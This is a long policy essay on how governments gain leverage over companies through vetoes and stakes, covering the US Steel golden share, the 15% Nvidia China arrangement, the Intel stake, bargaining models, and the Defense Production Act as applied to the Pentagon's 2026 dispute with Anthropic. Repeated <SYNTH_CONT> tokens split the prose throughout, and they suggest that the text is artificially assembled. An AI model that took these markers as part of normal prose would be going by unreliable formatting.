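In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel, about 40% above the market price and $20 more than an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered in August. US Steel's shareholders approved the sale in April 2024, but the United Steelworkers union wanted the company to stay American-owned. US Steel has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, a state that can decide presidential elections, and Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the deal.

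CFIUS concluded that the purchase threatened national security, but its members could not agree on conditions to address the threat. In December 2024 they left the decision to Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025 and reserved the president's right to issue further orders. The companies sued. Japan's prime minister and congressional Republicans lobbied Trump, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an analysis in the Harvard Law Review. In April Trump told CFIUS to start a new review of the deal.

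Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on 13 June 2025. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might threaten national security, but added that a national security agreement could reduce the danger enough. Biden's ban still applies unless the companies sign the agreement and continue to comply with it. They signed the same day, promising about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a golden share for the government, according to U. S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US stock market regulator. Nippon Steel completed the purchase five days later.

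### What US Steel needs permission to do

The full agreement has not been published, but US Steel had to write the vetoes into its charter, which is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the relevant article of the charter as filed in June 2025.

| Decision that needs consent | When the requirement ends |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter, except as the security agreement provides | No date given |
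| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No date given |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | No date given |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant, except for a temporary idling or an event outside the company's control | 18 June 2027 |
| Doing the same to any other production site, with the same exceptions | 18 June 2035 |
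| Failing to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendation on trade actions | No date given |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No date given |
| Letting its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a Midwestern index | No date given |
| Taking direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, with exceptions for some bank loans and for research in Japan | No date given |
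| Cutting employees' base pay | 18 June 2030 |
| Materially changing where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | No date given |

Any listed action US Steel takes without consent is void from the start, but a ruling that a plant's closure was void would not restart the machinery or bring back customers.

The item on trade actions, which in the steel industry are usually legal complaints about cheap imports, is worded as a veto but is in effect an order. US Steel needs permission not to follow the two departments' recommendation. Lawyers could word almost any order as a veto this way.

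Some of the other items are only loosely connected to security. The price floor, for instance, stops US Steel from greatly undercutting its American competitors, which benefits them at the expense of steel buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public summary, reported by Fortune (2025), also included a veto on transferring production or jobs abroad. The charter article has no separate clause on that, although the limits on closing plants cover part of it and the unpublished agreement may cover the rest.

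### Why the charter names Trump

The share's holder also appoints one director. Unusually, the charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The White House gave a different account, telling the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is" (Butler 2025, *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power*). *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, by the law firm Weil, notes that US Steel's press summary likewise referred to the consent of the president or his designee. Trump seemed to hold both views. The day before he approved the deal, he told reporters that "I control, or president controls" the share, and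 said he was a little concerned about who a later president might be.

The charter legally prevails over a press statement, so the White House was wrong. The next president will not personally have the power to give or refuse consent. In practice the difference is fairly small. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official quoted in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), pointed out that both departments are part of the executive and work for the president. A president who can dismiss both secretaries will usually get the answer he wants from them. But under the charter, Trump's successors will have the inconvenience of involving two departments, which he does not have to do.

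There was also some doubt about who owned the share. US Steel had said it would issue the share to the government, but on 20 November 2025 Trump wrote to the company's general counsel that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" it (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Both statements can be true if he holds it on the government's behalf. The charter gives him the right of consent only while he is president, so he would lose that power when he leaves office.

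In the same letter, Trump chose William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the share's powers. He appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to US Steel's board. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had described the president's appointee to the board as an independent director. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but he works in Trump's administration and stays on the board only as long as Trump wants.

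### A phone call about Granite City

US Steel wound down steelmaking at its Granite City plant, near St. Louis, by idling one blast furnace in 2019 and the other in 2023. After that, workers there rolled steel slabs from other plants into sheets for the construction, container, pipe and car industries.

In early September 2025 the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that it would stop sending slabs there in November and concentrate the work in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay anyone off or cut their pay. Under the charter, it could not close or idle the plant without consent before June 2027, except temporarily or for reasons outside its control. The company may have continued to pay the workers to avoid breaching the agreement.

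Lutnick phoned US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and said he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use his golden share, according to sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, adds that Lutnick called the plan to pay people at a plant that wasn't operating "nonsense". On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision, saying it would supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely" and had found a solution, which it did not describe.

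Accounts differ on whether Trump used the share. Paoli wrote that he did, and the Harvard note also treats the episode as an exercise of the veto. But the White House said that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The White House had reason to make the intervention sound impressive, so its more modest description is probably right. US Steel declined to discuss it.

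The Harvard note also reports that 800 people would soon have been out of work, which conflicts with the company's promise to keep paying them. Given that promise, Lutnick's intervention did not save them from immediate unemployment, although they might have lost their jobs soon after the protections ended because the plant would have had no work.

Because the company gave in within days, nobody had to decide whether its plan broke the agreement. The union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company replied that it was in full compliance. If the administration had formally refused consent, it would have had to argue that US Steel was idling the plant and that the exception for temporary idling didn't apply. Because a phone call was enough, it never had to make that argument, publish a decision or give reasons for one. The public learned of the threat because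 people told a newspaper about it and the White House was willing to confirm the story.

### Granite City and the union since then

The plant is now busier than before the dispute. US Steel began restarting one of the plant's two blast furnaces in December 2025. On 30 March 2026 it announced that the furnace was producing steel again and that the company had hired about 400 people to support it (U.S. Steel, 2026).

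US Steel attributes the restart at Granite City to customer demand and ordinary business planning. Burritt said the decision followed "several months" of analysis, according to U. S. Steel (2025), so the company may have been studying whether to make steel at the plant at about the time it was planning to stop processing slabs there. Demand may have improved. The company may also have decided that if the golden share meant keeping the plant open, it should make full use of it, or that a restart would please the administration. Nothing it has published distinguishes between these explanations. The restart weakens the claim that the government forced US Steel to keep a plant with no commercial future, but the company's choices after the veto over Granite City expires in June 2027 will be better evidence.

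The share also affected people who had no say in it. When the union began negotiating new contracts with US Steel and Cleveland-Cliffs in July 2026, the president's vetoes already gave workers at US Steel some protection they would normally have had to bargain for. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought this might help the union get similar promises from Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share. They also thought US Steel might be more reluctant to agree to higher wages and healthcare costs, because it needed the government's permission to change many of its investment plans.

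The union's main fear about Nippon Steel was that jobs would move to non-union plants inside the United States, and the golden share doesn't prevent that. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" for workers under a president who does not define himself by support for unions. The union continued to seek its own guarantees, and on 19 November 2026 it reached an agreement with US Steel that includes a commitment to invest $4.5 billion in plants with union workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

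### Why a court would probably uphold the share

The best case for the share's legality is in the Harvard note. It starts with section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which gives CFIUS and the president their power over foreign acquisitions. The president must find that an acquisition threatens national security, but he can consider any factor he thinks appropriate, and no court may review the finding.

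Congress did not give the terms of a security agreement the same protection. A company could ask a court to strike them down for failing to resolve the security concern the acquisition raised. But the executive defines that concern, so judges would be checking the government's remedy against its own description of the problem. The note reasonably concludes that this kind of review would do little to limit the executive.

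The only binding decision on the limits of section 721 is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The appeals court rejected the government's claim that no court could hear the case, but it gave Ralls only a right to fair procedure and left the judgement about national security to the president. According to the note, a government that has violated this right can correct the violation by holding further proceedings, and may well reach the same decision again. Ralls and the government eventually settled.

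*Ralls* therefore protects a company against a president who gives it no hearing, but offers little help against one who listens and then demands something unreasonable. US Steel would also find it awkward to complain about terms it had signed. The note emphasizes this consent, since CFIUS cannot get a golden share unless the company agrees to issue one. US Steel did agree, but it was in a poor position to negotiate because the alternative was the ban Biden had already imposed, and shareholders had been waiting more than a year for $55 a share.

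### Loyal to the national interest, or to the president

The note also argues that the share is good policy. Normally the government is a company's customer or regulator, and the company is free to pursue its own interests within the law. A golden share makes the relationship closer to one between an employer and an employee, in which the company owes the government some loyalty and must sometimes put the national interest before its own.

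The second advantage is flexibility. An ordinary security agreement sets fixed terms, which can stop making sense when circumstances change. With a golden share, the company can ask permission to close a particular plant and try to persuade the government that closing it would do no harm. This is a sensible argument for an industry in which demand rises and falls sharply, and some of the terms are no harsher than those CFIUS has imposed before. But the note recommends golden shares only for deals of moderate risk, because a severe danger may require firmer rules than a share provides, and when the danger is slight, the prospect of continuing interference may scare off a useful investor.

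Critics distinguish the national interest from the wishes of whoever holds the share. Techdirt objects that CFIUS oversight normally runs through agencies with expertise and continuity, but this charter gives the decision to one politician by name. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it is not normal for the government to get shares in the companies it reviews. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, denies that security had much to do with the arrangement, because the American military needs very little domestic steel and buys none from US Steel.

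These criticisms damage the argument from loyalty more than the argument from legality. If no court can question the president's view of national security, a company loyal to the national interest is in practice loyal to the president. Flexibility has a similar problem because the charter sets no criteria for consent. An official can be reasonable about a struggling plant but can also ask for a favour, and the company would find it hard to prove that the favour was the reason for the decision.

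Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who studies how governments screen foreign investment, criticized the arrangement on different grounds, arguing for the Atlantic Council in June 2025 that the government's enforcement options "are relatively weak". The Harvard note cites her view in a footnote but maintains that the rights are enforceable. Enforcement did not matter at Granite City, because US Steel gave way before anyone had gone to court or, apparently, refused consent in writing.

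That may mean the company expected to lose in court, or that a steelmaker which depends on the government for protection against imports would rather not quarrel with the administration about anything. In its statement on Granite City, US Steel called the administration "a great friend to the American steel industry". If the second explanation is better, the share could be powerful even if Bauerle Danzman is right about the law, because officials can threaten to use it without having to show that it would work.

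### From a steelmaker to an AI developer

The legal basis for the golden share would be the hardest part to copy for AI developers. CFIUS could demand the share because a foreign company wanted to buy US Steel, and no foreign company is buying Anthropic or OpenAI. Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. A developer that takes money from foreign state funds might fall within that power. But any conditions CFIUS imposed would have to address a danger arising from the investment itself, and it would be hard to explain why a fund's small stake means that the president should approve every new model.

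A government might still use another approval that a developer badly needs as leverage, as California's attorney general did when OpenAI wanted to restructure. More people would have to agree to the deal than at US Steel, where Nippon Steel bought the whole company and could accept the new charter as its sole owner. At Anthropic, the board and the shareholders would normally have to vote on a charter amendment, although the founders' majority might decide the outcome.

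An AI developer might also have a constitutional defence that US Steel lacked. The Harvard note finds no substantive constitutional right at stake in keeping steel plants open, but says a golden share that violated such a right could be vulnerable. A veto over what a model may say might violate one if the First Amendment protects the model's output. This defence could still fail, because on a narrow reading of *Ralls*, which the note mentions in passing, companies can challenge CFIUS's actions only for unfair procedure, not for violating their other rights.

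The wording of US Steel's charter could easily be adapted for an AI developer. The developer's charter could forbid it to "fail to follow" an official's recommendation on model releases or on what its models refuse to do, as US Steel's charter does for trade actions. The official could then give the developer orders, even though people would still call this power a veto. The charter could also forbid the developer to amend it without the government's consent, so the developer could not remove the clause by itself if a later president abused it.

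The public scrutiny at Granite City would be harder to repeat with an AI developer. US Steel had to tell 800 people that it planned to stop sending slabs to their plant, and local politicians and the union could see whether the work continued. A phone call asking a chief executive to change how a model answers questions about the president would leave no sign as visible as an idle plant, and neither party would have much reason to disclose it.

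## How a right to refuse becomes a power to demand

Howard Lutnick got US Steel to keep supplying the Granite City plant with a phone call, although the golden share only entitles the president to refuse. Officials can turn a right to refuse into a power to demand under four conditions. First, the company needs their consent for something it wants to do. Second, it loses money or its lead over rivals while it waits. Third, the officials can refuse, or leave the request unanswered, without giving reasons. Fourth, they can trade their consent for something unrelated to the request.

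### A price for consent

A simple bargaining model, with invented numbers for illustration, shows roughly what a company might give up to get consent. Suppose the company gains V if it may go ahead, and consenting causes the veto holder a loss of k, perhaps from political embarrassment or a security risk the holder cares about. The company offers the holder t, in money or favours. If they agree, the company ends up with V − t and the holder with t − k; otherwise, both get nothing. If they split the gain evenly, V − t = t − k, so t = (V + k)/2.

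With V = 10 and k = 2, the payment is 6 and each side comes out 4 ahead. If the holder has no objection, so that k = 0, the payment falls only to 5, which is still half the value of the project. These figures assume that the two sides split the gain evenly. A holder who could make one final offer would ask for nearly 10, while a company that could do so would offer barely more than k. But unless the company has all the bargaining power, it will pay something even to a holder who doesn't mind what it does.

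The cost k is what the veto holder loses, which may be much less than what the public loses. Suppose releasing a model would do 15 worth of harm, of which the president would feel only 2. The president would then sell consent for 6, whereas one who cared about all 15 would refuse, because the company would pay at most 10. A tradable veto can therefore fail the people who wanted it for safety, as well as those who feared it would be used to demand concessions.

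Economists and political scientists usually study vetoes without such payments. In the standard model, which *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) traces to Romer and Rosenthal in 1978, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. For example, policies might lie on a line, with 0 as the result of a veto and 1 as the proposer's ideal. If the veto player's ideal is 0.3, the proposer can suggest 0.6, which is as far from that ideal as 0 is. The veto therefore protects its holder only from outcomes worse than 0. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that this setting has no transferable utility, meaning that neither side can pay the other. If the proposer can offer favours in return for acceptance, a veto is worth much more to its holder.

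Secrecy helps the veto player even without payments. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* finds that when the proposer doesn't know which proposals would fail, the best strategy can be to offer a menu of options, from which the veto player often gets exactly what she wants. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that when bargaining runs over repeated rounds, her private information can largely cancel the proposer's advantage, although under some conditions the proposer does very well. An official who never explains what would make a model acceptable may have a similar advantage over its developer.

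### What brings the price down

The holder of a narrower veto can demand less because the company has less to lose. If officials can block only one use of a model, and the company earns 7 of its 10 from other uses, then V is 3. A veto holder with no objection to that use would get 1.5 instead of 5.

A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal work best together. Suppose again that k = 0, and that an appeal would cost the company 1 and succeed four times in five. If the court rules quickly, appealing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The company can then gain only 3 more from a deal, so an even split makes the payment 1.5. If the case takes so long that the release loses half its value, appealing is worth 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, and the payment rises to 3.5. Reasons improve the company's odds because they give the judge something to check. But an AI developer with a lead of a few months would gain little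 from even a strong appeal if it took a year.

The payment also falls if the holder wants the project to go ahead, which makes k negative. It is 3 at k = −4 and zero at k = −10. For example, a president who has promised voters a new data centre is in a weak position to withhold its permit.

Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018), in *Transactional Administration*, explain why deals weaken several of these limits. They describe how the first Trump administration made policy by bargaining with companies, beginning with an air-conditioning manufacturer's promise to keep jobs in the United States in exchange for local tax breaks. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take comments on it. A deal avoids that procedure, Congress cannot easily supervise it, and outsiders often lack the legal standing to challenge it. People who find rule-making too slow may see some of this as an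 advantage. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring think making policy by deal gives the executive too much power, and they propose openness, waiting periods before deals take effect and equal treatment of companies in similar positions.

### Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's China revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In August the administration said it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers and would take 15% of the revenue from those sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

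All four parts of the mechanism were present. Nvidia needed consent, waiting was expensive, the government had wide discretion over licences, and paying the US Treasury did not reduce the danger, because it did not make the chip less useful to the Chinese army. If officials thought the H20 was dangerous, they were accepting money for a risk that other people would bear. If they thought it was safe enough, they were charging for permission they had no security reason to withhold.

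The legal objections were serious. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, points out that only Congress can levy taxes. If the payment wasn't a tax, it might have been an uncompensated taking of property or a denial of due process. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law of 2018 bars fees for considering a licence application. But Nvidia, the obvious plaintiff, wanted the licences. It only warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue might expose it to litigation and help competitors that didn't have to pay.

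The 15% payment never became a published rule. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late August that the government had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving it. Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20 sales under the August licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

In December Trump announced a new bargain, covering Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, at 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes two measures, effective 15 January 2026, through which this one did take legal form. Under a Commerce Department rule, officials would consider licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested them. A presidential proclamation put a 25%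 tariff on advanced chips entering the country for customers elsewhere. The chips incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing, and the National Law Review notes that sellers cannot reclaim it when the chips leave. A duty on imports avoids the most obvious constitutional objection, even though these chips are imported only to be re-exported.

Washington has still collected very little. Nvidia (2026) told investors that China's government had also restricted purchases of the H200, and that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia has had to absorb the tariff. In the model's terms, Beijing also had a veto, and by using it shrank the V that Washington was trying to share.

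### A tenth of Intel

The Intel case involved money the government owed the company or might later owe it. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered grants to companies that made semiconductors in the United States, and Intel was its largest beneficiary. By mid-2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, with several billion more to come.

Much of the detail about what happened next comes from an Intel shareholder who is suing to cancel the resulting deal. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) cites a March 2025 report that Lutnick had signalled he might withhold promised grants. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately, after a senator raised concerns about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department 9.9% of its stock. Trump later said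 that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

The department received 433 million shares in return for $8.9 billion that the government had awarded but not yet paid. That works out to about $20.47 a share, below the market price. It can buy another 4.9% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% before late August 2030. The government has no seat on the board and has promised, with some exceptions, to vote as the directors recommend.

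Trump exaggerated when he boasted that he had paid "zero" for the stake, and so does Paisner, who makes the same point as a complaint. By late June 2025 Intel had earned and claimed only about $850 million of the $5.7 billion outstanding on its main grant. The rest depended on milestones, and Intel was slowing construction of its Ohio factories. The deal cancelled Intel's obligations under that grant as far as the law allowed. Intel therefore gained some certainty, although the administration had created part of the uncertainty by casting doubt on the grants.

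Paisner argues that the CHIPS Act allows grants and loan guarantees but not share purchases, and that no other law permits them. He also argues that Intel's directors gave in to extortion, and that the voting promise rewarded them personally by strengthening their hold on the company. Sandler agrees that the department had no explicit authority to buy stock in public companies. Intel warns investors that a court, Congress or the executive could decide that the transactions were unauthorised or void.

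The Commerce Department moved the suit from Delaware's business court to a federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Two weeks later the stake was worth about $36 billion, four times what the government had put in, Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) reported. The other shareholders have also gained since the deal, which may weaken any claim that it harmed them, but a higher share price does not give the government authority that Congress never granted.

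The government's stake in Intel gives it little control over the company, since it has promised to vote with the board. The government's other powers matter more. According to the D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026), the government may now be Intel's regulator, source of grants, defence customer and shareholder all at once. An official who wants something from Intel can use whichever of these roles suits the occasion.

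### A condition or an unrelated demand

People who favour a veto can fairly reply that governments routinely attach conditions to permission. A regulator that publishes its conditions, ties them to a risk and applies them to everyone is doing its ordinary job. In the model, a proper condition reduces k by making the project less dangerous, while an unrelated demand raises t without changing the danger.

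The chip measures of January 2026 contain both kinds of condition. Sellers must have the chips tested, check their customers' security, name certain remote users, and show that the total computing power they send to China stays below half of what their American customers receive. How well these requirements work is debatable, but each has some connection to keeping powerful computing away from the Chinese military or preserving the American supply. The 25% tariff does nothing to make a sale to China safer. The law draws a similar line for CFIUS, whose conditions must address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", in the statutory words quoted by Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*.

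A published demand is still a demand, not a condition, but publishing it makes favouritism harder, because every seller of a covered chip owes the same 25% tariff. This protection is limited, since a rule written in general terms can still apply to only one or two companies. The tariff covers two narrow bands of chip performance, and the commerce secretary can add exemptions.

The same request to an AI developer can be a safety condition or a demand for a favour. Early access to a model is a condition if officials use it to test whether the model can hack into power stations, but a favour if an intelligence agency uses it to hack into foreign networks. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon reduces a danger, whereas a rule against criticising the president protects only the president. One useful test is whether officials would accept another remedy that reduced the risk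 just as much. If not, they probably want the access or the rule for its own sake.

### What officials could ask of an AI developer

An AI developer needs several kinds of consent, or would under current proposals. The requests in this table are hypothetical.

| What needs consent | Why waiting hurts | What officials might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Rivals may catch up within months | Early or exclusive access, or changes to how the model discusses the government |
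| Building a data centre | Expensive chips sit idle and go out of date | Computing for government agencies, or an end to limits on military and police use |
| Selling shares | Investors may lose interest | Stock, a board seat or a golden share |

Officials can make demands even if they can only delay a release. Suppose a release is worth 10 today and loses 2 for every month of delay. An agency that can delay it for two months can threaten a loss of 4, and with k = 0 the even split gives the agency a payment of 2. A developer can bargain harder over a data centre if it could build in another state or country. Its bargaining position is weakest when the release at stake is its best model and a competitor's is nearly ready.

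AI developers are unusually tempting targets because they can offer favours instead of money. Changing how a model answers questions about the president might cost its developer 1 unit in engineering time and lost goodwill, but be worth 8 to the president. Both would prefer that to a cash payment of 5, which would cost the developer more and give the president less. The people misled by the answers would have no part in the bargain. R Street raises this worry about golden shares, asking whether companies will change model outputs, content policies and deployment decisions to suit the executive. A developer could also trade away limits on how its model is used. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up two such limits in 2026, and if officials had also controlled the company's next release, they could have offered to approve it in exchange.

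If the government owned a stake in one developer, it could demand more from that developer's rivals. OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. *AI*, an essay from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that a government with such holdings would have an incentive to make them profitable. If approving a model from Anthropic would reduce the value of the government's OpenAI shares by 4, then k rises from 0 to 4 and the even split rises from 5 to 7, even though the model is no more dangerous.

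### Calling the bluff

A veto holder who refuses permission gets no payment, so a company may suspect that the threat is empty and wait. If the holder never refuses, other companies will learn to wait too. Nvidia's response to the 15% demand offers some support for this. It left H20 sales to China out of its forecast and pointed out that no regulation required the payment. But the administration came back with a higher rate and a tariff to collect it.

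An official can also gain by turning down one company's payment if doing so persuades others to pay. Refusing a payment of 5 today loses the official 5, but if two other companies that would have held out then pay 5 each, the official comes out 5 ahead. Frontier developers are few, but they release models often and watch one another closely, so one well-publicised refusal could influence many later negotiations.

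Some executives already take such threats seriously. *Government by Deal, Corruption by Design* (DeHaven, 2026) cites a New York Times report that four technology executives had advised colleagues not to meet with the Commerce Department because they feared Lutnick would press them for shares or other concessions. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. A developer that avoided the department to protect its shares might also be slower to tell the government about a dangerous model.

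## Emergency powers over AI developers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president can already make demands of an AI developer without a new veto. The Defense Production Act lets him direct private industry for national defence, and procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers it regards as a security risk. In February 2026 the administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, then used its procurement powers against the company, because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. How much power a formal veto would add depends on what the government can already do under these laws.

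### The parts of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Three of its seven titles survive, including Title I, which contains the power to compel. Officials regularly use one part of Title I, the priority order, which moves the government to the front of a supplier's queue. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a priority order to an AI developer would get the government the same product as everyone else, but sooner.

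Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. They have otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it extends.

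Title III lets the government build up industries the military needs by lending to companies, guaranteeing their loans or promising to buy what they make. The government cannot force a company to accept this support, but a developer that wanted help with power plants or chips might accept conditions to get it.

Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers to report how they trained their most powerful models, how the models performed in safety tests and what happened to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers also had to report large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) notes. Many Republicans called this overreach, and Trump later revoked the order. Title VII also contains the power over foreign acquisitions that the government used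 to obtain its golden share in US Steel.

Unlike that last power, which is permanent, the power to compel lapses unless Congress renews it. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, the latest extension ran through September 2026, so a Title I order issued after that month is valid only if Congress has extended the Act again. The need for renewal gives legislators some influence over how presidents use the power. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act on American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

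### What the Act could make a developer do

The Pentagon might want a developer's model, a retrained version of it, or the existing model without the company's rules on how customers may use it. This table gives the likely position under each power.

| Power | Hand over a model | Retrain it | Drop its usage rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Yes for access the company already sells, doubtful for a copy of the weights | Probably not | Disputed |
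| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Disputed if the company doesn't sell copies | Disputed, with the company better placed | Disputed, with the government perhaps better placed |
| Financing (Title III) | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Information demands (Title VII) | Reports about it, though a demand for the weights is untested | No | No |

Most of the disputes depend on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon asks for Claude, Anthropic's main model, without the usage rules, it can argue that the model is the same and only the contract is different. Anthropic can reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those rules to anyone, so the Pentagon is demanding a new product. The regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but they also let the Commerce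 Department override that protection. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power, which refers to "such conditions" as the president thinks necessary, slightly favours the government. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, says neither side's argument is sure to win.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies don't ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has pointed out that the Act doesn't clearly grant that power. Courts have recently been reluctant to find vast powers in vague laws, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. The government's best answer is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

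In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. That precedent would help a developer only a little, because the FBI relied on an old procedural law that gives no express power to compel production, whereas the Defense Production Act gives one. A developer could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model involves editorial choices, so forcing a company to remove its objection to autonomous weapons would force it to express a view it rejects. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument.

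A developer that disobeyed an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein, who later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, argues that the Pentagon didn't need to win such a case if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. On this view, legal uncertainty weakens the company's position as well as the government's.

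### *Youngstown* and the steel mills

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the leading case on presidential seizures of industry. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking private property, but the government considered it too slow, so Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

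The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize factories to settle labour disputes.

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. When Congress has done neither, the action falls in a "zone of twilight", where its legality may depend on events. An order to retrain Claude could fall into any of these categories. The government would say that Title I authorises the order, while a developer would say that Congress left such a power out. A judge could also conclude that Congress, which has passed few rules on military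 AI, never considered the matter, and that would place the order in the zone of twilight.

*Youngstown* makes it hard for a president to seize a developer on his own authority, and he could not use the Act's procedure for taking property because it expired in 1953. But the case does not establish how clear a law must be before he can use it to give a developer orders. It also offers little guidance on how the government may act as a customer. The government can normally buy from whomever it likes, and the Pentagon used its position as a customer against Anthropic.

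### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The most detailed account of how the relationship broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Before the dispute, Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

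In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, a technical problem that might be solved. He also thought AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make this problem worse.

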